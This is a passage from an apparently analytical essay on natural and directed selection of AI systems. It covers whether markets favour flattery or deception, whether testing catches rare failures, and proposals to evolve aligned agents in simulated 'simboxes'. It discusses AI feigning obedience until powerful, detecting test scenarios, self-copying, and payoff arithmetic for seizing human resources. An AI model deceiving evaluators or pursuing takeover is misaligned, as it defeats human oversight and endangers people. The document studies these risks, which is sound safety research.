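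The more important objection is that breeders of AI systems want greater cognitive capacity, which could reduce human control, whereas a cow that gives more milk is no harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can write and run code. In terms of Lande's equation, the two sides disagree about whether capability and controllability have a negative covariance, and neither offers a measurement.

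Müller and his colleagues also point out that AI systems go through several stages of selection. A company may select for obedience, then a platform for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by many breeders with different aims, and that this variety makes it less likely that all systems will evolve the same bad trait. That seems right for traits on which users disagree. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, selection for length roughly cancels out. But a trait that helps under every criterion, such as being hard to replace, would still spread.

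Having several stages also weakens an argument in *The Selfish Machine?* that an AI system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish. Ofria's digital organisms had no motives to hide, yet they evolved to behave one way in his test and another way outside it. An AI system could face similar pressures if its developer's tests penalised manipulation but its users rewarded it. (Ofria's organisms did copy themselves, which made it easier for them to exploit the difference.)

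### What testing can miss

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even careful breeding of AI systems can go wrong, because as the systems grow more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by appearance and behaviour without understanding genetics.

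This history may not be reassuring, because tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million uses, it has about a 90% chance of passing a million independent tests without a failure. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million tests with no failures. Unlike a dangerous dog, which threatens the people around it, a flawed model can have many copies with the same flaw, and together they may reach 10 million uses quickly.

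Boudry also argues that language models can't be deceptive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, whereas a moth leaves more offspring if its wing patterns fool predators. That claim is too strong, because if misleading answers win customers, the company has a reason to keep the model and build its successor from it. In El and Zou's experiment, training on messages an audience preferred usually increased false claims. Companies also retrain models when they find deception, as Boudry points out, but they can't penalise deception they miss.

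*Reply to Boudry* cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or without authorisation. Müller and his colleagues say this ability did not come from evolution but could make an ecosystem scenario possible. Self-copying alone wouldn't satisfy Lewontin's conditions, which also require heritable differences in fitness.

The two sides disagree about how to act under this uncertainty. Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. Their recommendations differ less than their arguments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his colleagues want humans to keep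 complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Boudry still expects some AI systems to get loose eventually. Efforts to remove them would favour the ones best at avoiding removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He predicts a long arms race like the one with computer viruses, and notes that parasites and predators rarely wipe out their hosts or prey. He acknowledges that humans are an exception, since their intelligence and technology helped them drive several large animals to extinction. This exception may be the most relevant precedent, although he adds that feral AI systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones.

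### Harm without selfishness

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI is selected for usefulness, which makes it submissive rather than domineering. But a submissive system can also do harm, because it may encourage a user's delusions. The paper attributes cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide to chatbots that did this. Hendrycks disagrees with the paper about whether AI will be selfish, but he shares this concern and lists the tendency to flatter among the traits that could help AI systems spread.

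*Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (Ramsey and Tao, 2026) likewise attributes the danger to something other than selfishness. The simulations support separating danger from selfishness, since the agents in the arithmetic market became unreliable without any drive to survive.

Directed selection can also escape human control. Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI systems might plan their own evolution, in which case natural selection would matter even less. But this is reassuring only if the systems plan for what humans want. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces the random mutations of biological models with directed design by the AI systems themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares ordinary Darwinian evolution with two alternatives, one in which agents pass on what they have learned and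 one in which they also generate and select variants. When learning is effective enough, the first alternative adapts faster than Darwinian evolution, and the second adapts faster still. Faster adaptation leaves humans less time to notice that the selection criterion is wrong.

### Ideas that spread between agents

Text may spread from one agent to another without any change to a model's weights. Agents can read one another's messages, reuse stored notes and adopt instructions that seem to work. Hendrycks compares this kind of inheritance to the spread of human ideas, which doesn't require exact copying. Chassang interprets the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents as an example of ideas spreading between agents.

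Controlling who can copy a model's weights doesn't control how ideas spread among agents. Ideas can spread without being selected. For example, an early message might reach the most agents only because it had more time to circulate. To show selection, a study would need to compare ideas that had similar opportunities to spread, or include a neutral control in which agents pass on messages chosen at random.

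### What to measure

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage. They propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist in later instances;
- what produces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
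- what determines which variants continue, such as test scores or market performance;
- what the system can reach, such as cloud servers or robots.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, model merges and other inherited parts. Such records could help measure heredity, although many of these systems have no clear parents. An equation that Hendrycks cites, named after George Price, shows what else would be needed:

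$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is a trait of a system, *w* is its fitness, and Δ*z* is the difference between its successors' trait and its own. A bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of some systems spreading more than others, and the second is the effect of changes between a system and its successors.

Suppose two models have equal shares of the market. Model A flatters users in 20% of relevant conversations and model B in 40%, for an average of 30%. Customers prefer flattery, so A's successors end up with 40% of the market and B's with 60%. If the successors flatter users as often as their predecessors did, the average rises to 32%. The table shows how much the result depends on what the developers do.

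| How the developers build the successors | Effect of differential spread | Effect of changes between versions | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the behaviour the same | +2 points | 0 | 32% |
| Reduce flattery by 10 points in each | +2 points | −10 points | 22% |
| Copy from each other until both flatter 30% of the time | +2 points | −2 points | 30% |
| Both copy model B | +2 points | +8 points | 40% |

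In the second row, models become less flattering even though customers favour flattery, so flattery would increase if developers stopped correcting their models. Boudry cites newer models' better scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication is working, but those improvements could come from developers' corrections while the market still favours less aligned models.

The last two rows show that borrowing between companies can either cancel selection or strengthen it. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lines of descent mix. But if companies imitate the most successful product, its traits can spread faster than its market share. To find out which happens, researchers would need to measure the same traits in successive models, track how much each model is used, and record which features developers borrowed and why.

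It would also help to identify who controls copying at each stage. A company may have complete control over its model's weights but none over how users share prompts. If it releases the weights openly, it may lose control of those too.

### Which simulations resemble present practice

The closest matches are models in which people select on a test score, a price or approval.

| Present practice | What selects | Closest simulations |
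|---|---|---|
| Companies compare versions before release | Tests and staff judgement | Eicher's beliefs selected by an alignment test |
| Customers choose between products | Price, usefulness and appeal | The arithmetic market |
| Users adopt and modify models or agents | Many different preferences | The users who copied higher earners in Willis and colleagues' study |

None of these simulations closely matches reality. In Eicher's, for example, any changes to beliefs were random, whereas companies correct specific faults. Lo and Zhao acknowledge a similar limit in their model, since the organisations that develop and deploy AI systems also influence which ones survive.

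In Chassang's farms and Ely and Szentes's self-building machines, by contrast, human owners or market rules exist, but the agents' own choices determine how fast they multiply. Tierra goes further, with programs that copy themselves and nobody choosing between them. These models would become more relevant if AI systems began to acquire their own computing power and create successors without permission. Experiments show that some systems can already copy themselves, but Boudry and his critics give no example in their exchange of such copies evolving outside human control.

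## Could aligned AI be evolved on purpose in simulated worlds?

Companies already breed AI systems in a loose sense, since they keep and build on the versions that test well. A few researchers have proposed deliberately evolving agents in a simulated world that favours care for others, or obedience to people, and using only the results that turn out well. The proposals differ in what they select, who judges it and what they would take out of the simulation at the end.

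### From sealed worlds to simboxes

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating advanced AI inside a simulated world that has no effect on ours. People would watch how the agents behave and release only those that seem benign. Chalmers was wary of using evolution for this. He thought systems evolved to maximise their own reproduction would be unlikely to defer to humans, although designers could influence the agents' values through what they selected for. He also accepted that the isolation can't be perfect, because people have to observe the simulated world to learn anything from it, and observing it gives the agents a way to influence them.

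Richard Ngo began a series of posts called *Shaping safer goals* in 2020 and described its ideas as speculative brainstorming. In the post *Multi-agent safety*, he considers the possibility that general intelligence will arise in AI as it did in humans, through long competition and cooperation in a rich environment. The agents' basic reward, such as virtual food, would matter mainly because it kept them competing. They would learn to plan, communicate and form coalitions in response to one another.

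Ngo would add a large reward for obeying instructions from humans or their avatars. Many instructions should conflict with the agents' existing goals, so that only obedience reliably brings the reward. A short period of further training on real tasks would then move the agents out of the simulation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a similar scheme, which would mimic the evolutionary forces that made humans cooperative and also have people inspect the agents' inner workings.

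The most detailed plan comes from Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. His agents grow up in simulated worlds that he calls simboxes. At first they seek "empowerment", a general ability to influence the future, because this helps an agent learn almost anything. As an agent learns to predict what others want, its design gradually connects these predictions to its own goals, until the agent works to empower others. Selection acts on the design, and panels of human observers score how altruistic the resulting agents are.

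The hardest test comes when one agent has won power over its world. It can keep its power and leave all the others dead, or it can die to bring them back to life and empower them permanently. As a further check, the experimenters could take the losers out of the simulation and let them choose which winner's world to live in.

For most agents, little more than a score would leave the simbox. The experimenters could release an agent itself if they judged the benefit large enough to justify the risk. Otherwise, they would train a new agent with the winning design in the real world. Cannell's own view of minds gives reason to doubt that the new agent would also be altruistic. He argues that an agent's design constrains it only loosely and that its training data shape it most. If so, altruism in an agent raised in a village with magic is limited evidence about an agent of the same design raised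 on the internet. The switch to altruism would have to work whatever the agent had learned, so the experimenters would need to test it in very different worlds.

Contributors to the forum LessWrong have discussed the more literal idea of simulating human evolution in the hope of getting an AI that shares some of our values. Survival and reproduction would determine which agents were selected, and people would judge the agents only at the end, when deciding whether to let one out of the simulation. Some contributors think repeated games with mutual gains might be enough to produce basic cooperative values, but they expect respect for weaker creatures to be harder to obtain.

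### Would any society arrive at something like human morality?

All these plans would be easier if cooperation led every group of agents to similar morals. Curry's *Morality as Cooperation* treats human morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. The mathematics behind these problems isn't specific to humans, so *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an essay that applies the theory to AI, argues that intelligent agents that can gain from cooperating will have to work out rules for it.

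Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares this to convergent evolution, which gave sharks and dolphins similar streamlined bodies. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group. Groups without such a rule tend to die out, so any social species is likely to adopt one. She says convergence is possible but depends on cooperation remaining mutually beneficial.

The simulations partly support her. Reciprocity and help for relatives evolved from random genes, but the details varied. Wang's agents, for example, evolved different social preferences in two fairly similar games.

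The argument is weakest for agents much stronger than those they deal with. When people return 3 points for each point of help, direct reciprocity can keep an AI system helping if the chance of another round is above one third. If the system learns to make most of what people supply, so that their help is worth only 1.25 points, the chance has to be above 0.8. If their help is worth less than 1 point, direct reciprocity can't keep the system helping, however likely another round is.

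A strong agent may also be able to take what it wants. Suppose trade with people brings the system 2 points a round for ten rounds on average. Seizing their resources brings 100 points if it succeeds and ends the trade if it fails. An attack then earns more on average than trade if its chance of success is above 20%. If trade brings only half a point a round, that threshold falls to 5%. Growing stronger therefore increases the incentive to attack, since it makes an attack more likely to succeed and leaves the system with less to lose.

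*Morality as Cooperation Part III*, by a defender of the theory, concedes most of this. Its author notes that even the strongest human can lose to a few others acting together, so everyone needs allies. Nations, however, can overpower a weaker neighbour. European settlers in the Americas, for example, had far more power than the indigenous population and little interest in trading with them. The author expects the danger from AI to rise dramatically if the human share of the economy falls too low, and does not resolve why AI agents should count humans as part of their group.

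Sekatskaya argues that a stronger agent might keep its morals because it values them. People who care about babies would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, even for a reward, and an AI system that identified with its values might likewise refuse to delete them. This plausibly explains how one agent could preserve its care for humans, but the agent must already have that care. Selection could also remove it from a population without any agent choosing to give it up. If some copies lose it by accident and spread faster, they will replace the copies that would have refused the pill.

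She also expects several powerful systems to exist, each with a reason to stop any other from taking over. But these systems may police one another under rules that ignore humans. In Chassang's farming game, a self-enforcing rule against sharing with humans was even harder to displace than a rule requiring it.

### Goodwill towards the weak

Agents that evolve together may help only their own kind, as most of Hammond and Axelrod's coloured agents did. One suggestion from the LessWrong discussions is to randomly choose which agents are strong and which are weak in each round. An agent that may be weak next time seems to have a reason to want the strong to be kind.

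In the donation game, suppose the strong agent in each pair can give up 1 point so that the weak one gains 3, and a coin flip decides which agent is strong. In a well-mixed population, helpers still die out, because an agent's kindness doesn't make others kinder to it.

The result is different in self-play, where a model trains by playing against copies of itself. Both players follow the same policy, so assortment is complete. A helpful policy earns 1 point on average, and an unhelpful one earns nothing.

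After release, however, an AI system much stronger than people would always be in the strong role. It would keep helping if it had learned to help the weak, but it would stop if it had learned to help because it might be weak next time. Both policies would have scored the same in training, so researchers can't tell from the score which one the system learned.

### Agents that behave well for the judges

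Ngo worries about a similar ambiguity. Suppose an agent learns in the simulation that amassing resources is useful, and people then train it to run a company without hoarding. It could give up its old goal, or it could feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo considers feigned obedience more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas giving up the goal means removing something that long training has reinforced. He therefore wants to reward obedience in the simulation, before other goals become fixed.

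One reader replied that agents in the simulation might also obey only to survive or gain resources. Ngo answered that obedience training could begin perhaps a fifth of the way through, when goals are easier to change, and that the instructions could conflict directly with the agents' other motives. He agreed that the concern remains.

Another reader pointed out that rivals could exploit agents that obey a voice from the sky, for example by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that distrust any instruction outside the usual format. After release, these agents might ignore a person who phrased a request differently.

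Cannell's answer is to put the agents in worlds without modern technology, where they would have no concept of a computer or a simulation and would never receive the judges' scores. He also wants worlds without belief in a god who rewards kindness after death, because that belief would give agents a selfish reason to be kind.

Agents that don't know they are being tested can't deliberately pretend to be aligned, but selection could still produce agents that only appear aligned to the judges, because the experimenters choose which designs to keep by their scores. Ofria's organisms knew nothing about his test and still evolved to pass it. Cannell would let the judges inspect the agents' thoughts, which should help, although he expects that inspecting every important decision in detail would take too many resources.

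Agents that must not know they are in a simulation also can't be built on today's language models, which were trained on text about simulations and tests. Sekatskaya cites a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that the internal states of Claude models could mark a test scenario as fake before the models wrote anything. Ignorant agents would have to be trained from scratch on text or experience from their own world.

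The test of the victorious agent also has a statistical problem. Each world produces only one such choice, so the experimenters would need a great many worlds to rule out rare failures.

### The computing cost

In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom asked how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. A rough estimate along their lines assumes that 10<sup>25</sup> neurons were alive at any time over a billion years, or about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, and that simulating one neuron takes 1,000 operations per second. The total is

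$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 3\times10^{16} = 3\times10^{44}\ \text{operations}$$

Cannell puts the fastest graphics chips of 2022 at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A million of these chips would need about 10<sup>16</sup> years, hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe. To finish within a year, designers would have to make the process about 10<sup>16</sup> times more efficient.

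Researchers could certainly reduce the computation needed, for example by selecting directly for intelligence, which nature never did. But Shulman and Bostrom also noted that observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Earth's history therefore doesn't show that repeating evolution once would probably succeed, and a programme might need many attempts.

Breeding human-level agents would take far less computation if researchers already knew how to build them. Cannell estimates that 30 years of human experience corresponds to about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A thousand agents in each of a thousand generations would require 10<sup>31</sup> operations, or about 300 years on the same million chips.

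More chips would help only up to a point, because generations have to run one after another. If agents lived ten times as fast as people, a 30-year life would take three years and a hundred generations would take 300 years. Cannell doubts that very large speed-ups will be possible for agents on the scale of a human brain.

His own plan avoids most of this cost because it doesn't repeat evolution. Researchers would copy the mechanisms behind human altruism and use simboxes to compare designs. He thinks this would ideally add only the cost of one more training run. But the plan also relies much less on selection. If researchers can't design the switch from selfishness to altruism themselves, comparing a few designs is unlikely to find it.

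### Could selection find the right values?

Even a successful breeding programme might produce the wrong values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that suggest this. Suppose a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill caused this belief. The belief may still be true, but she no longer has good grounds for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values lack justification in the same way, because natural selection shaped them and it doesn't track moral truth.

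Dale and Saad direct these arguments at human values, which many researchers want AI to share, but the arguments apply at least as well to values that evolve in a simulation. A perfect simulation of human evolution would reproduce the same values, including any favouritism towards one's own group. Convergence wouldn't help much either, because if a thousand simulated societies arrived at the same norm, the benefits of cooperation could explain their agreement whether or not the norm was correct.

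Human judges could select for what they consider right, which might track moral truth better than selecting for survival. But evolution also shaped the judges' values, so the argument applies to those values instead.

The debunking arguments are controversial. Dale and Saad note that accepting one that casts doubt on all values at once would mean giving up so many beliefs that people may be right to reject it. Narrower versions target particular values, such as selfishness or favouritism towards our own species, and breeders could respond by selecting against those values.

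Some philosophers, including Sharon Street, avoid the problem by holding that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. On this view, there is no independent moral truth for evolution to have led us away from. But a simulated society with a different history might have a different morality that was correct for its members, and that morality might give humans no special place.

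Debunking arguments can matter even to someone who only wants AI to serve human interests and may not mind whether its values are correct in some deeper sense. Dale and Saad point out that an AI system might change its values because it found such an argument convincing, whether or not the argument was sound. A system that learned how people had bred it to be kind would be in much the same position as the woman who learned about the pill.

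### What the experimenters would owe the agents

The more realistic a simulated world is, the more its agents may matter morally. An agent complex enough to choose between its own life and everyone else's might also be able to suffer, and selection requires many agents to fail. Dale and Saad mention the further concern that agents with moral status may have a right to some say in their own values.

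Cannell gives priority to preventing human extinction but suggests some inexpensive concessions to the agents. Experimenters could avoid or fake some of the agents' pain, and they could store every agent of moral worth for later revival. He estimates that storing the 10 terabytes needed for a human-sized mind costs about $100 a year, or $100 million a year for the million agents in the example above, though he expects compression to reduce this greatly. Storing the agents wouldn't undo any suffering they had already experienced.

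Sekatskaya would go much further, with a social contract under which deleting a digital agent is a crime and agents own their weights and the computing power they need. This would rule out breeding by deletion for agents that qualified. She also predicts that agents forced to adopt human values will treat them as constraints to escape. Cannell's agents would have no reason to pretend, because they wouldn't know that anyone was controlling them. But this protection could end when they left the simulation and learned where they came from.

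### A smaller experiment

Researchers could test the central hope on agents too simple to raise serious moral concerns. They could breed small neural networks, with no exposure to human text, in a world where cooperation is an advantage. They would then introduce a new kind of creature that is weaker than the agents and can't repay help. The newcomers should be easy to tell apart from the agents. Otherwise, agents might mistake them for their own kind and help them by accident.

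If the agents helped these strangers more than agents from a neutral control did, their goodwill would extend beyond the group in which it evolved. The experimenters could then make helping require a greater sacrifice, make the agents still stronger, and let them keep learning, to see how long the help lasts. They could also compare populations whose members had alternated between strong and weak roles with populations whose roles were fixed.

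Parts of this experiment have been done, but no published experiment appears to have bred goodwill among agents and then tested whether it extended to weaker outsiders. Wang's agents could help only fellow players, Metoyer's evolved rewards concerned objects, and Chassang's farms began with a written instruction to share with humans.

A failure would be a strong reason not to pay for a version with human-level agents, particularly if the agents ignored the strangers even when they would lose almost nothing by helping. A success would be harder to interpret, because a much more capable agent could work out that it no longer needs anyone's help, which small networks can't do.
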